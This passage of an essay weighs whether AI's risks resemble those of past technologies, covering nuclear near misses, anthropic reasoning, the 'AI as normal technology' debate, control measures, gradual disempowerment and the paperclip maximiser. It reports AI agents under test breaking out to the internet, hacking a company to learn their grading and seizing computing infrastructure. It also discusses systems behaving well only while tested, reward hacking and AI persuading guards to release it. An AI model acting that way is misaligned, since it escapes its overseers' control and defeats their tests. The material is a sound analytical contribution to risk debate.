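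But Bostrom does point to a weakness in how people usually read the record. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews seven upheavals, from writing to the internet, and concludes that societies absorbed all of them into new institutions. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. The institutions that absorbed that shock belonged largely to the Europeans who had caused it. Bostrom observes that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, the European inventions that made the exchange possible come close to a black ball.

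### Two nuclear near misses

No technology has caused human extinction, but that record doesn't show how close any has come. There is some evidence of how close nuclear weapons came.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer also on board, helped talk the captain out of it. Other officers remembered the episode differently and doubted that the captain had come close to firing.

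On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Bostrom cites an estimate by Carl Lundgren (2013), based on a list of such incidents, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the odds of war over Cuba had been between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was very low throughout, and in both incidents several more people would have had to make mistakes before a war began. Still, much depended each time on one officer's judgement, and another might have judged differently. A full nuclear war would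 probably have left survivors, so these cases are evidence more about catastrophe than extinction.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so any civilisation that checks its history for such an event will find none, whether it was safe or lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that leaves no observers.

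An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has a simple model of the effect. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

With *P* at 20% and *Q* at 10%, the share is 2.4%. Survivors who took that share for the true risk would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight. If *Q* is zero, they will find a clean record however large *P* was.

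Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that people could not discover such an event in their own past, but denies that this biases the record. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might agree. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, yet his survival is still good evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. Surviving 100 technologies is likewise much more probable if the typical risk is low. The model leaves this out because it includes only histories with survivors.

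Thomas's argument seems stronger, although philosophers still disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Even if there is no bias, the track-record argument gains little, because the clean record is sound evidence only for the 3% bound.

### Predictions of doom that failed

Opponents of restriction can point to another record, that of people who wrongly predicted disaster. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged him to a bet on whether resources were running out, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. The world's population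 grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was partly lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tried the same bet on other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. But Simon also had an explanation for why such forecasts tend to fail. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it or for a substitute. That is a good reason to distrust the next prediction that a metal will run out, but it has much less to do with a machine that people might be unable to switch off.

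Some warnings, such as the one about CFCs and the ozone layer, did not come true because people acted on them, so they should not count as false alarms. Other warnings may be early. Alexander, in another post on Astral Codex Ten, imagines someone who keeps raising the dose of an untested drug while a friend objects each time. Nothing happens at 100, 250 or 500 milligrams, so he stops listening, and 1,000 milligrams kills him. The friend had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so the safe doses had not proved him wrong. This argument is fair, but it could excuse any warning. The friend would be more useful if he said in advance which results would reassure him.

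It is also hard to tell from past forecasts who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

### Cowen's argument from history

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen draws on a broader history to argue that people "should take the plunge" with AI. He says nobody foresaw at the start what printing, fire or fossil fuels would lead to. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would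 still choose to have printing. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, extinction included, as a distant possibility. He especially distrusts long arguments for doom, because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving extermination a 1% chance wouldn't help, because there is no reason to think the possibilities are equally likely. Alexander himself estimates a 33% chance of human extinction from AI.

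Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to choose a low probability. Cowen also isn't consistently agnostic, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. But Alexander's own rule, which assigns a probability of 50% under total uncertainty, is not much better. Someone following it would put the chance that AI kills everyone at 50%, but they could also split survival into several outcomes, give each outcome equal probability, and arrive at a much lower number.

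However, Cowen has a second argument, which the reply barely addresses. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever happens with AI, so things cannot stay as they are. The proper comparison would then be between a turbulent world with AI's benefits and one without them. He adds that international cooperation is unachievable and that waiting would let China take the lead. These claims may be wrong, but they are about specific alternatives, so evidence can support or undermine them.

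### A danger that theory settled

People can occasionally assess a risk without a track record. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had exploded such a bomb, and centuries of experience with gunpowder were irrelevant, so physicists calculated whether it could happen. Such a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported in 1946 that, at any temperature, the air would lose more energy through radiation than fusion could supply, and the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, partly because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation" (quoted in Bostrom).

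They were right to be careful. In 1954 the designers of another American bomb, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

Projections are most reliable when they rest on both theory and a record of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe hits Earth. With AI, most of what matters depends on technological progress and how people govern it, and no one has equations for either.

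### Faster progress and an earlier end

Even if technology keeps improving lives, getting it sooner isn't necessarily better. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end.

Suppose that humanity has 200 years left, and that the combined value of everyone's lives rises steadily from 100 units a year now to 300 in the last year. The total is 40,000. An invention puts the world ten years ahead of schedule. If the end still comes on the same date, as it might if an asteroid caused it, every year is worth 10 units more and the total rises by 2,000. But if a fatal technology ends humanity, that technology also arrives ten years sooner. People live through the same sequence of years with the first ten missing, and the total falls by 1,050.

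Progress could also postpone humanity's end, for example by giving people the means to deflect an asteroid. Past improvements can't show how further progress will affect the timing, and Ord concludes that this uncertainty undermines the case for speeding up progress in general. He suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress come first. His calculations leave out the benefit of faster progress to people alive today. A patient with a fatal disease has good reason to want the cure ten years sooner, whatever happens in 200 years.

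### If nothing in the past is close enough

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Estimates are therefore guesses, and they differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

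If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, history can't justify a low estimate of the risk either. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand because earlier technologies were safe has no better reference class than someone who puts it at one in ten. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, raised a similar objection there. He asked how they could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to make things worse if the forecasts were so unreliable.

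Part of their case doesn't depend on how likely AI is to cause harm. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a claim about the burden of proof, and someone could accept it while thinking AI quite dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between taking a number from history and taking a lesson from it. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the view that AI is a normal technology, meaning a general-purpose technology like electricity that people can stay in control of without drastic intervention. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar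 reasons. This is a better use of history than counting inventions because it identifies a cause, and people can check whether that cause is still operating.

But how fast firms adopt machines doesn't show whether people can control them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) draws on history to argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. That may well be true of the past, but somebody did control the technologies in question.

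## The features said to set AI apart

Whether people can control AI depends on its features, so it has to be compared with past technologies feature by feature. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives an early list in a section called "Superintelligence is different". Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might be the last invention people need to make, would speed up progress in every other field, and would lead to still more capable versions of itself. He adds that it would be easy to copy, might arrive suddenly, could act on plans of its own, and need not have humanlike motives or a humanlike mind.

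The first three of these eight features are not independent, because they all follow from the assumption that the machine would be better than people at research. Most of the eight also describe something nobody has built. Bostrom concludes that people should be wary of predicting superintelligence by extrapolating from earlier breakthroughs, not that they should hold it back. The same paper recommends building it "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

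The list also needs to be updated with two features, opacity and goals that come from training. Bostrom assumed that designers would specify a superintelligence's motivations, but developers now train their systems and only partly understand the result.

In the table below, a difference is one of kind if the precedent lacks the feature, and one of degree if the precedent has less of it than AI does. A difference of degree can still matter. The atomic bomb differed from earlier bombs in the size of its explosion, and it changed how governments thought about war.

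| Feature | Closest precedent | What is new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Electricity, computers | One system does many kinds of mental work | Degree |
| Autonomous planning | Chess programs, autopilots | Plans can take account of the people in charge | Kind, among machines |
| Goals from training | Dog breeding | Developers of a machine have to infer its goal | Kind, among machines |
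| Opacity | Medicines that nobody could explain | The system may behave differently in a test | Degree |
| Cheap copying | Software, computer worms | The copies can do skilled work | Degree |
| Speed | Automated trading | Fast action in many activities at once | Degree |
| AI that improves AI | Machine tools, chip-design software | The technology may do the research itself | Degree so far |

### Generality and planning

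Nearly every industry adopted electricity, but it supplied only power, and people still had to design each lamp and motor that used it. Computers came closer to AI, since one machine could do any calculation that someone wrote a program for. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the progress since then as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Machine learning was one rung, because it let programmers supply examples instead of working out the logic. Chatbots are a few rungs higher, since a user can get a translation by asking for one.

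Even so, more generality could weaken one of the mechanisms behind the good record. Workers who lost their jobs to machines found new ones because each machine did only a few things. If one system could learn new jobs as quickly as people invented them, fewer would be left for displaced workers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whatever machines can do becomes cheap, and people turn to the tasks that machines can't do yet. That has been true so far, but it depends on such tasks continuing to exist.

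Planning is a bigger departure from past technologies. A chess program anticipates its opponent's moves but has no model of the person who might unplug the computer. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, can in principle account for its overseers' responses when it plans. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). It is hard to name an earlier machine that did anything comparable.

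But people often do such things too, which is why firms employ auditors. Societies have thousands of years of practice at controlling agents that make plans, although those agents were no more intelligent than the people controlling them.

### Goals from training, and opacity

An ordinary program does what its code specifies, and a programmer who finds a fault can usually trace it to particular lines. The developers of a modern AI system choose a score that rewards the behaviour they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it scores well. A system can earn the same score by pursuing different goals, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing agent that circled indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

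Animal breeders had a similar problem long ago, when they selected dogs that chased well and some of those dogs chased sheep. In this respect, AI therefore differs in kind from earlier machines but in degree from earlier living things.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained to maximise a single badly chosen score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. This is plausible for the boat, whose failure was obvious, but less convincing for a system whose goal leads to good work nearly all the time.

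Opacity means that engineers can read every number inside an AI system and still be unable to predict what it will do. Doctors had a similar problem with aspirin, which they prescribed for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They relied on the effects they could see in patients.

Such experience is a weaker guide with AI. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. That error was unintentional, and investigators found it. Unlike a drug such as aspirin, an AI system that can plan might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Opacity is therefore much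 more worrying when a system can also plan.

### Copying and speed

Once developers have trained an AI system, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it on, whereas every new surgeon takes more than a decade to train. The Morris worm could already spread copies of itself, but those copies could do very little. Copies of a capable AI could do skilled work, which would bring AI's benefits to people much faster.

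Replacing a thousand doctors with a thousand copies of one AI system would also remove a safeguard, because doctors make different mistakes and catch some of one another's, while the copies would tend to make the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss, though they regard the concentration of power as the larger problem. Hardware limits copying, since the most capable models need expensive processors, and a stolen copy does no harm if nobody can run it.

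Trading programs already act faster than anyone can follow. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people handle such speed by automating only the fast part of a job and keeping control of the whole, as they do in nuclear reactors. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators tightened the circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Such rules work well when the fast system does one thing in one place. If the same system writes software, moves money and sends emails, there may be no single place to stop it.

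### AI that improves AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that no previous technology could accelerate its own development autonomously. Technology has long contributed to its own improvement. Nineteenth-century engineers used lathes to make more accurate lathes, and chip designers now use software that runs on earlier chips. But people did the research in both cases, so the paper's claim is right. An AI that did AI research itself, and so built better AI researchers, would be capable of recursive self-improvement, as the field calls it.

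Whether that would lead to an explosion depends on two quantities. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes AI research *s* times as fast, while the next doubling needs *r* times as much research, because people and machines make the easy discoveries first. If one doubling takes time *T*, the next takes *T*(*r*/*s*), and the one after that takes *T*(*r*/*s*)². When *r* is larger than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows down. When *s* is larger, the doublings come faster and faster, and even an endless series of them would fit into a finite time:

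*T* + *T*(*r*/*s*) + *T*(*r*/*s*)² + … = *T* / (1 − *r*/*s*)

With *T* at 12 months and *r*/*s* at 0.75, the total is 48 months. Real progress would run out of chips, electricity or things to discover well before the end of the series, but it might go a long way first. If *r*/*s* is 1.25 instead, the second doubling takes 15 months and the third almost 19. Nobody knows the ratio for future systems, and a modest change in it can switch the forecast from progress speeding up to progress slowing down.

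*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. The group expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years of the reply's publication. It predicts rapid progress without a sudden jump, and compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

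### Methods, applications and adoption

On the normal technology view, AI will become much more capable but will spread slowly from the laboratory to the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, such as large language models; applications, the products that firms build with those methods; and adoption, which requires people to change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly while applications and adoption change little.

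Applications take time because developers have to learn from mistakes, and some mistakes are damaging. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars crash millions of times to learn from it. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a system has to learn it separately in each workplace.

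People can underestimate how much work remains if they judge AI by its test scores. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The score is weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam mainly tests subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, which illustrates how much adoption can involve. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The economic historian Paul David explained that the large gains came after owners redesigned the factory around the flow of production, with separate motors for the machines. Workers also got more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train people differently.

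Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "deployment is not diffusion", since millions of people can have access to a tool that few of them use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

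The AI Futures Project looks at similar evidence and thinks AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Figures on doctors' use of AI show how the two sides can reach such different conclusions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The 76% includes any doctor who has ever typed in a treatment plan to check it. The 12% is closer to what matters for the economy, but the higher figure shows how easily doctors can start using AI without hospital approval.

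### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about control that doesn't depend on slow adoption. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. So a more capable AI would not automatically be more powerful. It could threaten human control only if it also acquired power, and people can try to prevent that.

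They set out two ways to intervene. Those who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system would get power whatever people did, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from getting the power. They borrow their methods mostly from engineering and computer security:

- audits before release and at intervals afterwards, and continuous monitoring;
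- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it at a set threshold;
- least privilege, the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires;
- actions that people can reverse, and simple, reliable AI systems that watch the more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or a competitor would do without one. They expect firms to choose good controls largely out of self-interest. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads in safety, while its rival Cruise lost its licence and had to shut down. On social media, by contrast, harms are hard to attribute to a particular product, and firms had much less reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media.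 They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an argument about power.

Their confidence also depends partly on the claim that AI won't be more intelligent in any useful sense than people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit in both.

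AI Futures Project finds it odd to set the limit exactly at the current human level, since people with better tools have repeatedly surpassed the best forecasters. In response to the objection that intelligence is too vague for such comparisons, it cites a 2017 parody in which the same reasoning is used to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human, with examples such as whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better tools are their point, since a person's abilities include the tools that person can use.

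*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This doesn't quite test the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. But it counts against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

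The chess example is also a problem for them, because they concede that a human teamed with a chess AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If other work goes the same way, people with AI will still be as capable as AI, but only by following its recommendations.

### What slow adoption does not slow

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without "the slow process of organizational adoption". They say their case on misuse always depended instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

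Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them first on their own systems, where they had better access than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

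Critics extend the point from attackers to the AI itself. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, not the average hospital, determine how fast AI is adopted. It worries most about governments, armed forces and above all the AI companies, which face few of the barriers that slow other firms. A system that escaped control inside such a company would not need anyone else to adopt it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the agents behind the July attack took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

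The group agrees that audits and limited access are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would be enough later. It uses espionage to explain why. Ordinary computer security can assume that a spam filter has no hostile intentions. An intelligence agency can't assume that about its staff, so it screens them for loyalty as well as locking its files. Similarly, if an AI system is clever enough to look for gaps in every control, its goals matter as well as the controls.

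Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that someone can consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety, since the arguments hardly overlap. This concession matters because readers persuaded by the comparison to electrification may also feel reassured about control. The history of factories does not show that least privilege will hold. An agent is more useful when it has more access, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish.

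They argue that AI could not remove most of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the system, in laws, organisations and the time it takes to run experiments. But they acknowledge that recursive self-improvement, more than any other development, would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

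### Task lengths, research and adoption in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how quickly agents are improving. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the tasks to AI systems and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls *h* the system's 50% time horizon. According to METR's figures, this horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It grew more than 250-fold in three years.

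The measure has serious limits. A 50% success rate is too low for most work. If *β* were 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR also calls results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks also have clear measures of success, unlike much of what people do at work.

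O'Neill and colleagues project that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, based on earlier data in which the length of tasks AI can do doubled every seven months. They note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Also, a system that can do a task 5,000 times as long isn't 5,000 times as capable in any ordinary sense. Still, the trend has become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates are about four months.

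AI companies have adopted their own products quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about the figure.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. This is compatible with the 26%. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times for 26%. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time, counting the experiments and decisions that hold up other work.

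The quality of the research also matters. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a test in which agents were given the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models have already replaced the ones tested.

Outside the AI industry, adoption is much slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), which presents remarks from a historians' meeting, concludes that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

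These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy and the AI Futures Project on the AI companies. The share of firms using AI and the share of research that Claude leads are different quantities, so their growth rates aren't directly comparable. But a company that reorganised a quarter of its research in six months clearly didn't need the forty years that electrification took. Whether this makes research faster matters more, and so far the speed-up is modest.

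### Losing control by handing it over

Most of these arguments concern a system that acts against people's wishes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how passive loss of control could spread until people lose influence over their own societies, without any AI rebelling or seizing power.

One argument for treating AI differently is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have no vote, since they can strike, refuse to serve or take their money elsewhere. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions need people less.

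Every decision behind the change could be sensible. A retailer lets AI decide what to stock because the AI chooses better, and a rival that keeps people in that job loses money. As wages shrink and more tax revenue comes from AI firms, the government has more reason to listen to those firms. They can then press for laws that make it easier to replace people, and AI-written news and entertainment may make all this seem natural. Each step makes the next one easier, and by the time most people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

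States that rely on oil revenue are the nearest precedent. Their governments need citizens' taxes less, and many have treated their citizens badly. Norway's strong institutions made it an exception, but it still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and army.

There are good reasons to doubt that humanity would lose control completely. People would still own the AI and could vote to take decisions back. If only a few owners kept control, the result would be extreme inequality, which is a different problem. AI could also help ordinary citizens understand what was happening and organise against it. But ownership and votes depend on courts and officials to enforce them, and those institutions would also be relying on AI.

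Narayanan and Kapoor are more sympathetic to this worry than to the fear of a sudden takeover. They take the gradual damage from AI very seriously, although they think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and blame it on the current path of capitalism. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. That incentive protects people from AI that performs badly, but gradual disempowerment comes from AI that performs well, when the market rewards the firms that hand over the most to it. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to help keep people in control, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to pass such rules as they come to need their citizens less.

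## The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of active loss of control, in which a system's own behaviour defeats every attempt to stop it. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen with AI systems that do what their owners ask. Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in two short passages of his 2003 paper. In the first, he imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers builds such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't say what happens to people, but nobody could live on a planet like that.

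### What the story takes for granted

The machine has a single goal that never changes and has no upper limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an exact version in *Paperclip maximizer*. The machine scores each possible future by adding up how long every paperclip in it lasts:

*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and each *t* is the number of seconds one of them lasts. The machine always picks the action with the highest expected score among those it has evaluated. Saying that it "wants" paperclips means only this and does not imply that it has feelings. A hospital adds nothing to the score, so the machine would treat it as a source of steel for paperclips.

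Such a machine would also keep its goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. This would make it impossible to reform. Bostrom argued that, by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, and he thought this a good reason to build one with a clearly defined top goal.

The story also depends on the machine being overwhelmingly capable. An early version of *paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's discussion site LessWrong, describes a machine with the same goal but roughly human intelligence. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them, much as an ordinary business would. Bostrom supposes instead that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could thwart anyone who interfered. He thinks that even one confined to an isolated computer, with only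 a text link to the outside, might persuade its handlers to release it. His evidence is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so the experiments are weak evidence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), replies that such a system would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of factories, power stations and robots. That is a fair objection if the machine is isolated, but developers now connect their agents to software tools and sometimes to the internet, and many people will do what they are asked if they are paid.

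The third assumption is that nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake. Once the machine is powerful enough, this follows from the other two, since it would make fewer paperclips if people switched it off. But at first its builders could presumably have stopped it. The story works only if nobody notices the wrong goal and acts on it during that period. Most of the serious objections concern this period.

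### Neither broken, misused nor hostile

The machine kills people because their bodies and everything they live on contain atoms it can use for something else. It isn't faulty, nobody is using it to commit a crime, and it has no grudge against anyone. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise separate misalignment from misuse and accident. In misalignment, no user means harm and the system works as people designed or commanded it to, but the design or command didn't match what they meant.

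The usual remedies therefore don't apply. Police can arrest a criminal and engineers can repair a fault, but better engineering would only help this machine make more paperclips. This is why people who want AI restricted cite it as a case without precedent in past technology.

They are only partly right about that. Leaded petrol poisoned people for decades without being broken, misused or hostile, so terrible harm from a working product is an old problem. But the petrol itself could do nothing to stop governments from banning it, whereas the product in Bostrom's story would act to keep people from withdrawing it, and that is new.

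### Who thought of it first

The earliest known mention is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He wrote of a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", without explaining the example. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July that year, but he must have written it earlier, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. The paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

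Yudkowsky tentatively claims to have come up with the idea. "As far as I know, it's me," he told the podcaster Sam Harris, before adding that it could still be Bostrom (MIRI, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, 2018). In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier and fuller message that he remembered writing, but apparently nobody did. LessWrong's editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians list. On present evidence, Yudkowsky put the example in writing first, and Bostrom published the first full account of it.

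### A foolish instruction or a goal nobody chose

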